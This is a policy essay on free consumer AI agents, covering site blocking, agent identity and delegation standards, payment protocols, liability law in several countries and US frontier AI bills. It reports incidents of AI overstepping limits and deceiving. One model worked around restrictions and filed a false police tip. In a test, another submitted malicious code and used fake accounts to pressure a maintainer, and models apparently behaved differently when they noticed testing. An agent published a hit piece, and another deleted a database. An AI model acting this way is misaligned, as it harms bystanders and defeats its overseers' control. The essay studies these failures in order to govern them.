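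Amazon blocked Meta's Muse at about the same time. Meta had declined Amazon's request to be removed from the agent (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses personalised recommendations. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords.

The Comet decision may not protect Muse, which works from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, or Pickle, which runs its browser on remote servers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) suggests that agents connecting from their provider's servers may have less protection than Comet. That would be a strange result for the public, because the less protected agents would be the ones that suit people with cheap phones rather than people with good computers.

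### Complaints, comments and code that somebody has to read

AI also makes it easy to write documents that an institution has to take seriously. By November 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued more than 500 court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented, such as non-existent precedents. Judges and opposing lawyers have to look up each false citation before they can dismiss it. The catalogue contains only cases where a court noticed. Most of the material probably came from chatbots, and a person still had to file it. An agent that could file documents by itself would remove that step.

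Public consultations are vulnerable because officials have to consider comments from people they can't see. In a 2019 experiment, the student Max Weiss used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. These made up more than half of all the comments received, and people Weiss asked to tell them from genuine comments did no better than chance. Weiss later withdrew the AI-written ones. An agent can also help someone who has a real grievance but writes poorly, so a limit on AI-written text would silence some of the people an agency most needs to hear from.

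The best figures on the burden come from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's security reports appeared to be AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, so a worthless one could take 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total, while its sender might have spent a minute on it.

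In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for security reports, to remove the incentive to send junk. Stenberg later wrote that most of the junk had stopped and that good reports were increasing. Good reports benefit curl's users, but somebody still has to read them and write the fixes, so better agents can also add to the workload.

### Two incidents with outsiders

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live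 internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The police were less forgiving. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip ended up marked as spam, but that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Both assessments are reasonable, because this tip apparently did little damage but a more believable one could have occupied detectives or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

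The second incident happened in a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no harm resulted. In its assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

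The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that gives the right answer about bystanders will treat them properly. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

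One incident arose from Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use, and the other from a test with safeguards off. Neither involved a free consumer product, so they can't be used to estimate how often Muse or Pickle might harm an outsider. But they show that outsiders may have trouble identifying who is behind an agent's actions, which is also a problem with consumer agents.

### Blocking and charging

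Websites try to keep agents out by banning them in their terms, refusing connections from known addresses, and looking for clicking that is too fast or regular for a person. But agents are hard to spot when they use a customer's own account and the ordinary pages, as Coupang has found. Strict blocking also favors agents that pass as people over those that identify themselves. Coupang's new terms forbid users to conceal their identity, but the company still has to detect those who do.

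Charging lets a site admit agents and recover some of its costs. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began testing a system called pay per crawl, aimed at software that collects web pages for AI companies:

1. The software asks for a page.
2. The site replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The software repeats the request and agrees to pay, or leaves.
4. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site.

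Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced a similar method the same year, x402, which lets software pay directly with digital currency.

Nobody has a comparable system for telephone calls, but the clinic example shows how one might work. A charge of $1.67 would cover five minutes of the receptionist's time. Someone using a free agent to phone five clinics would pay $8.33, and might call only two instead. The clinic could refund anyone who booked. But a charge brings back the price barrier that free access removed, so a benefits office should not charge people to ask about their benefits, whether they call themselves or use an agent.

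A cheaper solution is to give agents separate access to services. If the clinic published prices and available appointments in a form that software can read, an agent could check them in a second without involving the receptionist. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls for "agent channels" that separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. Agents could then slow each other down, but not people. Korail's official connection for AI for All is an example, although its benefits depend on which agents can use it.

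### Showing which company's agent is calling

With an agent identifier, a website can see which agent is visiting and on whose behalf it acts. Ordinary web traffic has no reliable equivalent, because browsers send a line of text naming the software, but any program can send the same line.

Signed requests fix part of this. The agent's provider creates two linked numbers, called keys, and publishes one while keeping the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. Each signature also names the website and expires, so a copied signature works only briefly and only on that site.

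OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way in 2025. That year the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a group to standardise the method under the name Web Bot Auth. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell approved shopping agents from malicious software, is based on the same method.

A signature proves which company sent an agent, but not whether the agent is safe or which user it works for. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an identifier for each running copy of an AI system, linked to information such as its safety certifications and past incidents. A website could then admit an agent with a good record, or report a bad one to its provider. No general system of this kind exists. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST began work on standards for agents,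 including ways to identify and authorise them.

### Proving that a person delegated the task

A mobile operator that receives a call from an agent needs to know whether the account holder asked for the call and what the agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using three digital documents, or tokens, to show this. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third records the specific powers the user grants the agent.

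Suppose a customer wants an agent to query a phone bill. The customer logs in and grants the agent permission to see the last three bills until midnight. The agent presents its tokens, and the phone company checks their signatures and shows it the bills. If the agent then tries to cancel the contract, the company refuses because the permission doesn't cover it. The customer never gives the agent a password, and can withdraw the permission before midnight.

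The design builds on OAuth, the standard that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another, so many companies already have some of the technology. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to other software, also uses OAuth. But no shared format exists for telling any company what a consumer's agent may do. 안 reports that Korean operators accept documents from a human representative for some tasks but have no clear procedure for an agent. For now, they phone the account holder when a request needs an identity check. This is safe, but it takes an employee's time and cancels much of the user's saving.

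### Payment mandates

Payments need stricter proof because a shop, a bank and a customer may disagree about what the customer approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, uses signed records called mandates. A customer who is present signs the exact basket and price. If the customer will be away, they sign instructions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $100 each, and the agent can only complete a purchase that fits them. The bank or card network also receives a record that an agent took part.

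If an agent pays $300 for a ticket, the mandate shows whether the customer allowed the purchase, but not whether they understood what they signed or whether another seller had a better offer.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released a rival system, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in the same month, and used it for purchases inside ChatGPT. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers the whole purchase from search to returns. Shops can therefore use real products already, but they have several standards to support. A small shop may support only the one that brings it the most customers.

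### Reaching the person responsible

In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, and the agent then published a blog post attacking his character. Shambaugh, who describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), could not tell who was running the agent. OpenClaw's users install it on their own machines, so its makers had no central way to turn the agent off.

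*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "identity binding", which links an agent to a legally accountable person or company. One version would work like a car's number plate. A website would see only a code, and the provider would disclose the user's name if a court ordered it. This would protect privacy better than giving every website the user's name, but the provider would need to know who its users are, which raises the same problems as identity checks on accounts. Someone running an open-weight model at home could leave the code out, so websites would have to decide whether to admit agents without one.

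A contact address would be easier to introduce. If an agent's requests named a team at its provider that had to respond within hours, a website could report a fault without learning who the user was. If the Philadelphia tip had included a signature and such an address, the police could have questioned Anthropic about it the same day. The Chan paper also proposes ways to reverse an agent's actions. This would work for an order that a shop can cancel, but not for the time an employee has spent on a pointless call.

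### Who may refuse an agent?

The appeals court in the Perplexity case thought banning the assistant "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). People have long sent relatives, secretaries and travel agents to act for them. A person who can't use a website because of a disability, or can't wait on hold during working hours, may depend on such help. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) supported Perplexity, and the browser maker Mozilla joined the brief.

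But a human representative can make only so many calls, which protected the people who had to answer them. Amazon adds that a shop should be able to choose its partners. It compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's wish not to take part. The comparison is fair when the app lists the restaurant's dishes under its own brand, but weaker when a customer sends an agent to buy something from their own account. Amazon hasn't always followed this principle. In January 2026, independent shops complained that its own agent, Buy for Me, had listed their products without asking.

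The right to refuse agents is strongest for a small business whose customers can easily go elsewhere. A restaurant that won't take calls from agents does little harm. This right is weaker for a dominant shop, and weakest for a public service such as a railway, where people have no alternative. Even a public service needs to limit harmful behaviour, such as constant checking for seats or fake reviews, but it can do so with rules that apply to every agent, without keeping a list of favoured companies.

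South Korea shows how such a list might develop. Musinsa restricts automated proxies but is a partner of both OpenAI and KT's AI for All group. Naver blocks Pickle but admits Dots. Korail says it applies the same rules to all companies, and that the state-backed groups have access because they use its official connection. Nam quotes a startup official who asks whether everyone has an equal chance to use that connection. Foreign companies might also challenge the arrangement as a trade barrier.

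The cost of making agreements favours large companies, even if nobody intends it to. If 50 agents each needed a separate agreement with each of 200 services, their developers would have to negotiate 10,000 agreements. OpenAI can afford the lawyers for this more easily than Pickle, which has six employees. With one shared standard, each agent and each service would have to connect only once, making 250 connections in total. Small developers would still need to prove that their agents were secure, but all 200 services could accept the same independent certificate.

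If websites admit only large companies' agents, those companies gain the most, followed by the shops that partner with them. Users might get safer agents, since a large company has more to lose from a scandal. But they would have fewer to choose from, and a free agent that can reach only its partners' shops may miss a better offer elsewhere. The large shops could also end up paying higher commissions, because the agents would have few rivals. Korail could avoid many of these problems by publishing the conditions for using its connection, opening it to any agent that meets them, and capping how often each passenger's agent can check for seats.

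## Liability, consumer law and bills on powerful AI

Who is liable when an agent causes harm depends on the country and the kind of harm, and one errand can cause several kinds. Suppose Clara asks her free agent to buy a pushchair for her friend Jonas and have it delivered to his flat. The agent orders the wrong model for $400 and forwards the seller a whole email thread in which Jonas gives his address and mentions that he has lost his job. Clara has lost money, and some of Jonas's private information has been exposed even though he never used the agent.

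### Sending the pushchair back

The shop can usually hold Clara to the order, because the law generally treats software as a tool of the person who uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 US states have adopted, software can form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's automated system, but it does not clearly help someone whose own agent chose badly.

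The older consumer right to cancel an online purchase may help more. In the European Union and Britain, people can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. South Koreans have seven days. The United States has no such general right, so Clara would depend on the shop's returns policy there. The same mistake might cost her $20 in postage in Europe and up to $400 in the United States. But the European right doesn't cover flights, hotel rooms or event tickets for a fixed date, and booking these is among the most advertised uses of agents.

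If the shop's own software had misdescribed the pushchair, the shop would be responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), likewise tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built it. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

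### What a provider owes someone who paid nothing

EU law gives people who provide personal data in exchange for a service many of the rights of paying customers. Under a 2019 directive on digital content, a service has to match its description and work as well as people can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the provider must fix it. A paying customer may also get a price reduction. Clara can't, because she pays no money, but she can end the contract even over a minor fault. The directive leaves any claim for the $400 to national law.

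These rights apply only if the provider uses her data for more than supplying the service and meeting its legal duties. If the agent is free, she could therefore have fewer rights against a provider that fully respects her privacy than against one that trains its models on her email.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), looks more promising. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products without the injured person having to prove negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). Agents already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. However, a substantial modification can make an old agent count as a new product.

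Under the new European Union directive, software is a product even if it runs in the cloud, and an AI company counts as its manufacturer. This also applies to software supplied free of charge, if supplying it is part of a business. The directive's preamble also mentions products made for publicly funded services, so a European version of AI for All would probably be covered.

However, the directive compensates only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover financial loss or breaches of privacy on their own, so Clara gets nothing for the pushchair and Jonas gets nothing for the leaked email. They would have a better case if the agent had erased Clara's only copies of her family photographs, or had ordered Jonas a meal with nuts after she warned it about his allergy.

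For the harms it does cover, the directive removes several of the defences a provider of a free agent might try:

| The provider's argument | How the directive treats it |
|---|---|
| The user paid nothing | Irrelevant if the company supplied the agent as part of its business |
| The terms cap compensation at $100 | The cap has no effect on these claims |
| A stranger hijacked the agent | The company still pays in full if a defect let the stranger in |
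| The agent developed this behaviour by itself | The company remains liable for unexpected behaviour that causes harm |
| The user approved the action without reading it | A court can reduce compensation for negligence, but must consider foreseeable lapses of attention when it judges the design |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | A valid defence if the company can prove it |

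A company would struggle to use the last defence for prompt injection, which researchers have documented for years.

Proof is often the hardest part of a claim against a software company, because the company holds the records of what its agent did. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

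The directive doesn't cover open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it doesn't require a volunteer who publishes an agent for free to compensate people the agent harms. But a company that builds the volunteer's code into its own product is liable for the whole product. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company's open-weight release, which may be free to download and still serve the company's business. Someone harmed by an agent running on a neighbour's computer could have a claim only against the neighbour.

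### The friend who never signed up

Jonas's best claim in Europe is under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Anyone harmed by a breach of the regulation is entitled to compensation, including for distress, even if they were not the company's customer. Clara is probably exempt because she was handling his details for a private purpose.

Jonas would still have to show that the provider broke the rules. The provider might argue that Clara decided what to do with the emails and that it only processed them on her behalf. Jonas could reply that Clara asked only for a pushchair, and that the provider designed the software that forwarded the thread. How courts settle this will matter to many bystanders, because an agent that reads email handles the data of everyone who writes to its user.

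The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, but AIhub notes that the proposal has been withdrawn. The directive might have made it easier to recover some of the losses that the product rules exclude.

The EU's AI Act mainly sets duties for companies and doesn't give injured people a general right to compensation. Its transparency rules, which had an enforcement date of 2 August 2026, require AI systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI. This should help restaurant staff who answer calls from agents. Stricter duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and decisions about public benefits, but the EU has delayed these until December 2027, as Haggard notes. An agent that only shops for its user would probably not count as high-risk.

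The delay also affects compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Claimants can't use a breach of the high-risk duties to trigger this presumption until those duties apply.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, and in 2025 it consulted the public on manipulative design and unfair personalisation. Rules on these practices could cover an agent that steers people towards shops that pay commission, but they would not compensate Clara if her agent simply made a mistake.

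### The same errand in America

In the United States, Clara would find it harder to claim from the provider. The provider's terms probably limit what it owes her, and American product liability law generally doesn't compensate for purely financial losses. She could argue that the provider had misled her about what the agent could do.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices misleading claims about AI services. In 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000. But individuals can't sue under the FTC's main law, and state consumer laws vary. One important California statute protects people who buy or lease goods and services, so a company could argue that a user who paid nothing isn't covered.

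Jonas would have even less to rely on, because the United States has no general federal privacy law. California lets residents sue over data breaches, but only those exposing listed details such as Social Security numbers, passwords and medical information. The list does not include addresses or job losses.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to show why the company is responsible. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports on a June brief from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. The brief found that no existing case law settles whether the model's provider, the company deploying the agent or the user should pay. Its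 examples include an agent that deleted a company's entire production database.

The European think tank interface suggests moving responsibility from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. Its model is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which makes a company responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives. The principle is sensible, because a user who doesn't choose each step can't prevent each mistake. But an agent can switch between acting alone and asking permission several times in one task. If every approval moved responsibility back to the user, providers would have a reason to ask for approval constantly, which would make users less attentive.

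### Korea, Britain and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been fully in force since January 2026. Companies have extra safety duties for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and they must manage the risks of AI in ten "high-impact" fields, which Haggard says include energy, healthcare, hiring, public services and nuclear operations. They must also tell people when a service uses generative AI. These rules don't compensate Clara. Korea's product liability law covers movable goods, so it is doubtful that that law applies to software by itself.

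Jonas would be better placed under Korea's privacy law, which requires a company that mishandles personal data to prove that it was not at fault and lets a court award up to three million won without proof of the exact loss. The same rules apply to the companies running AI for All. The privacy law doesn't cover users who lose money, so the companies' terms will be worth reading for what they promise those users.

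| | EU | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Clara return the pushchair? | Yes, within 14 days | If the shop allows it | Yes, within seven days |
| Can she recover her losses from the provider? | Depends on national law | Difficult unless it misled her | Depends mainly on the contract and proof of fault |
| Can Jonas claim for the leak? | Yes, if the provider broke privacy law | Probably not for these details | Yes, unless the company proves it was not at fault |

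Britain has no special law on consumer agents, so its regulators apply existing rules. When Meta launched Muse there on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said that the company's terms must be fair and that it must not mislead people or leave out key information. But British law gives free users such as Clara fewer rights than EU law does, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015's quality standards for digital content generally apply only if the user paid for it.

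The CMA has also considered a personal agent that shops, negotiates and switches providers for its user. According to the law firm Ashurst, the risks the CMA identifies include switches to the wrong deal and hidden incentives. The suggested safeguards include accepting liability for what the agent does and requiring the user's confirmation. For paid recommendations, these safeguards would partly meet the duty of loyalty that privacy scholars have proposed.

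Other British regulators published statements at the same time. Paul Arnold, head of the data protection regulator, said people must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data (Faisal, 2026, *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wants clear limits on agents that handle money. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) describes the regulator's examples of good and poor practice. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

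These regulators depend on companies to tell them what is coming. On 16 November, four of them wrote to ministers that engagement had "not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore, who writes about digital government, adds that Britain has no published position on agents that use public services for citizens. A mistaken benefits claim can do more damage than a mistaken purchase, and it has no 14-day right of return.

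China's rules depend first on whether a service is open to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI make providers of such services responsible for the generated content and for users' personal data. A draft on human-like AI companions, published in December 2025, would require a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The draft shows that a government can tie duties to the number of users, though neither document was written for agents that shop and make bookings.

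### Three proposals in Congress

The main federal proposals concern the most powerful models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
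|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Form | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |

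None of the three is law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

The July version of the FRONTIER bill had Republican sponsors and aimed to replace differing state rules with one national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally backed it.

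Under MONITOR, a company that wanted to move 100 million free users to its newest model would have to wait for approval. Free users would keep the older model in the meantime, which would matter little to someone booking a train. Hashim and colleagues describe the approval as applying to a model, so a company that had it could presumably offer the model to 100 million people as easily as to 1,000.

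The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier policy blueprint, warns that an approval requirement is effective only if CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An overstretched agency would have to delay models or approve them without much scrutiny.

The proposals differ on who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, supports "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a press release published by Capitol Releases. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. Competing verifiers might innovate more, but if developers choose and pay them, the strictest one could lose customers. The White House has given leading developers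 until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, without waiting for Congress to decide.

SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. These tests could reveal dangerous hacking ability before a free tier made it widely available. They might not reveal faults like Muse's access to Signal messages, which evaluators could find only by testing the finished product on ordinary phones and computers.

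Under SAFE, developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help Jonas, who is a third party, but not Clara, who is the user. It also wouldn't help the receptionist who has to answer calls from agents comparing prices, because the users intended those calls.

Liability would also make a free tier more expensive as it grew. Suppose ten million light users each delegate ten errands a month, and one errand in 100,000 does $300 of damage to an outsider. The developer would owe $300,000 a month, about 1% of what inference costs at Meta's standard price. If one errand in 1,000 did such damage, the developer would owe $30 million a month, roughly doubling the cost of the service. A careful developer could easily afford to keep its service free under such a rule, but a careless one might have to limit access or make its agent safer.

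Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. The government could, however, order emergency halts almost immediately. Senator Mark Warner's package of July 2026 deals more directly with consumer agents, alongside pre-release testing and other subjects, according to The Framework (2026).

### What the laws count

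Few of these laws depend on how many people receive an agent or how much capacity each person gets.

| Law or proposal | What triggers its main duties |
|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect that causes certain kinds of damage |
| EU AI Act | The use of a system, or the power of a model |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute, or use in a high-impact field |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, with more duties for developers with high revenue |
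| MONITOR and SAFE | An advanced model |
| British consumer law | Dealing with consumers |

Two EU rules are partial exceptions. The EU can consider the number of users when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The EU's Digital Services Act also places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but a personal agent may not count as either.

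A company could therefore give a modest agent to 100 million people and stay below the thresholds for powerful models, while a laboratory offering a stronger one to 1,000 customers would have to file safety reports. That is reasonable if the danger is a pandemic, but it makes less sense for the harms that free agents have caused so far, such as leaked chats and wasted time.

The number of users can matter even if the law already protects each of them. Some harms, such as longer telephone queues, grow faster than the number of users. And when each victim loses only a few minutes, none of them has a reason to sue, even if the total loss is large.

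The definition of a catastrophe raises a similar problem. SB 53's definition covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the federal draft from which FRONTIER grew dropped the single-incident condition. That change might let a regulator add up many smaller losses with a common cause, but it would not cover ordinary errors, which are separate events even if they involve the same product.

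### Insurance and compensation funds

Governments could make providers take account of scale by requiring insurance, as most countries do for drivers. A provider with more users would pay a higher premium, and one with a poor safety record would pay more per user. Jonas could claim from a solvent insurer even if a small developer had gone out of business.

Insurers can price ordinary mistakes once they have enough data, but failures that hit many agents at once are harder to price. If one planted message hijacked 1% of ten million agents in a day, at a cost of $300 each, the losses would be $30 million. At the rate in the earlier example, ordinary claims would take more than eight years to reach that total. Some American insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from general business policies. A strict insurance requirement could also shut out small developers and volunteers whom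 no insurer would cover, so lawmakers might limit it to services above a certain size.

A compensation fund could pay small claims without a lawsuit. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. A 1% levy on inference would raise about $300,000 a month from ten million light users, enough to pay the ordinary claims in the example but not the cost of handling them. The Product Liability Directive already allows national funds for people who can't get compensation because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, preferably financed without public money.

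The drawback is that careful providers would pay for careless ones. The fund could charge higher rates to providers with more claims, but then it would need to establish fault, at least roughly. The fund would also attract fraud, because a person could easily use an agent to stage a $300 mistake. Requiring the provider's log of the agent's actions would make false claims harder, but honest claimants would then depend on the provider to keep good records.

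### Expanding a free service in stages

A regulator could require a free agent to work safely for a small number of users before it reaches more. If an agent completes *n* errands without a harmful incident, the true rate of such incidents is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one errand in 100,000 causes harm, a provider would therefore need 300,000 errands without an incident. That would take three months with 10,000 users each running ten errands a month, or about nine days with 100,000 users.

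Testing for everyday mistakes would therefore cause only a short delay. AI for All could have run such a test between its closed trial and its opening to millions of people. But the test can't rule out catastrophes, because 100,000 users would need 250 years to show that fewer than one errand in a billion causes one.

The figures also include only the incidents that somebody notices. Clara might never learn that her agent forwarded the emails, and a provider that wants to expand has little reason to look for such cases. Outside auditors could check a random sample of errands, but they would have to read people's private messages or rely on volunteers. Providers also change their models every few months. If each change restarted the count, companies might postpone safety fixes, but if the count never restarted, the record could describe an agent that no longer exists.

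### A right to an agent

The proposals above would limit free access or make providers pay for its harms. A legal right of access would instead protect people from losing it arbitrarily. EU banking law has a useful precedent. Since 2016, anyone legally resident in the EU, including people with no fixed address, has had a right to a basic payment account, although a bank must still refuse an account that would break money-laundering rules.

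A similar right could guarantee access to a modest agent and require the provider to give reasons and allow an appeal if it closed the account. This would help honest users whom fraud detectors flag by mistake. Companies object that they would have to serve people they suspect of misuse, and that explaining exactly why they closed an account would teach criminals how to avoid detection. A provider could give the full reasons to an independent reviewer and a shorter explanation to the user.

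It is harder to decide what the right would include. A fixed allowance could soon be obsolete, while a right to the newest model would be expensive and conflict with releasing dangerous abilities in stages. Small companies might leave the market if the duty to provide access fell on every company, but limiting it to the largest could make them the official gateway to public services. A government that promised everyone an agent might also feel free to close its telephone lines and in-person counters.

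A narrower right would avoid much of this by guaranteeing that people can still claim a benefit or see a doctor without an agent. Public offices would lose some of the savings they hoped for from automation. But the right would protect people who refuse to use an agent as well as those who have lost access to one, and nobody would have to decide how many tokens a citizen needs.
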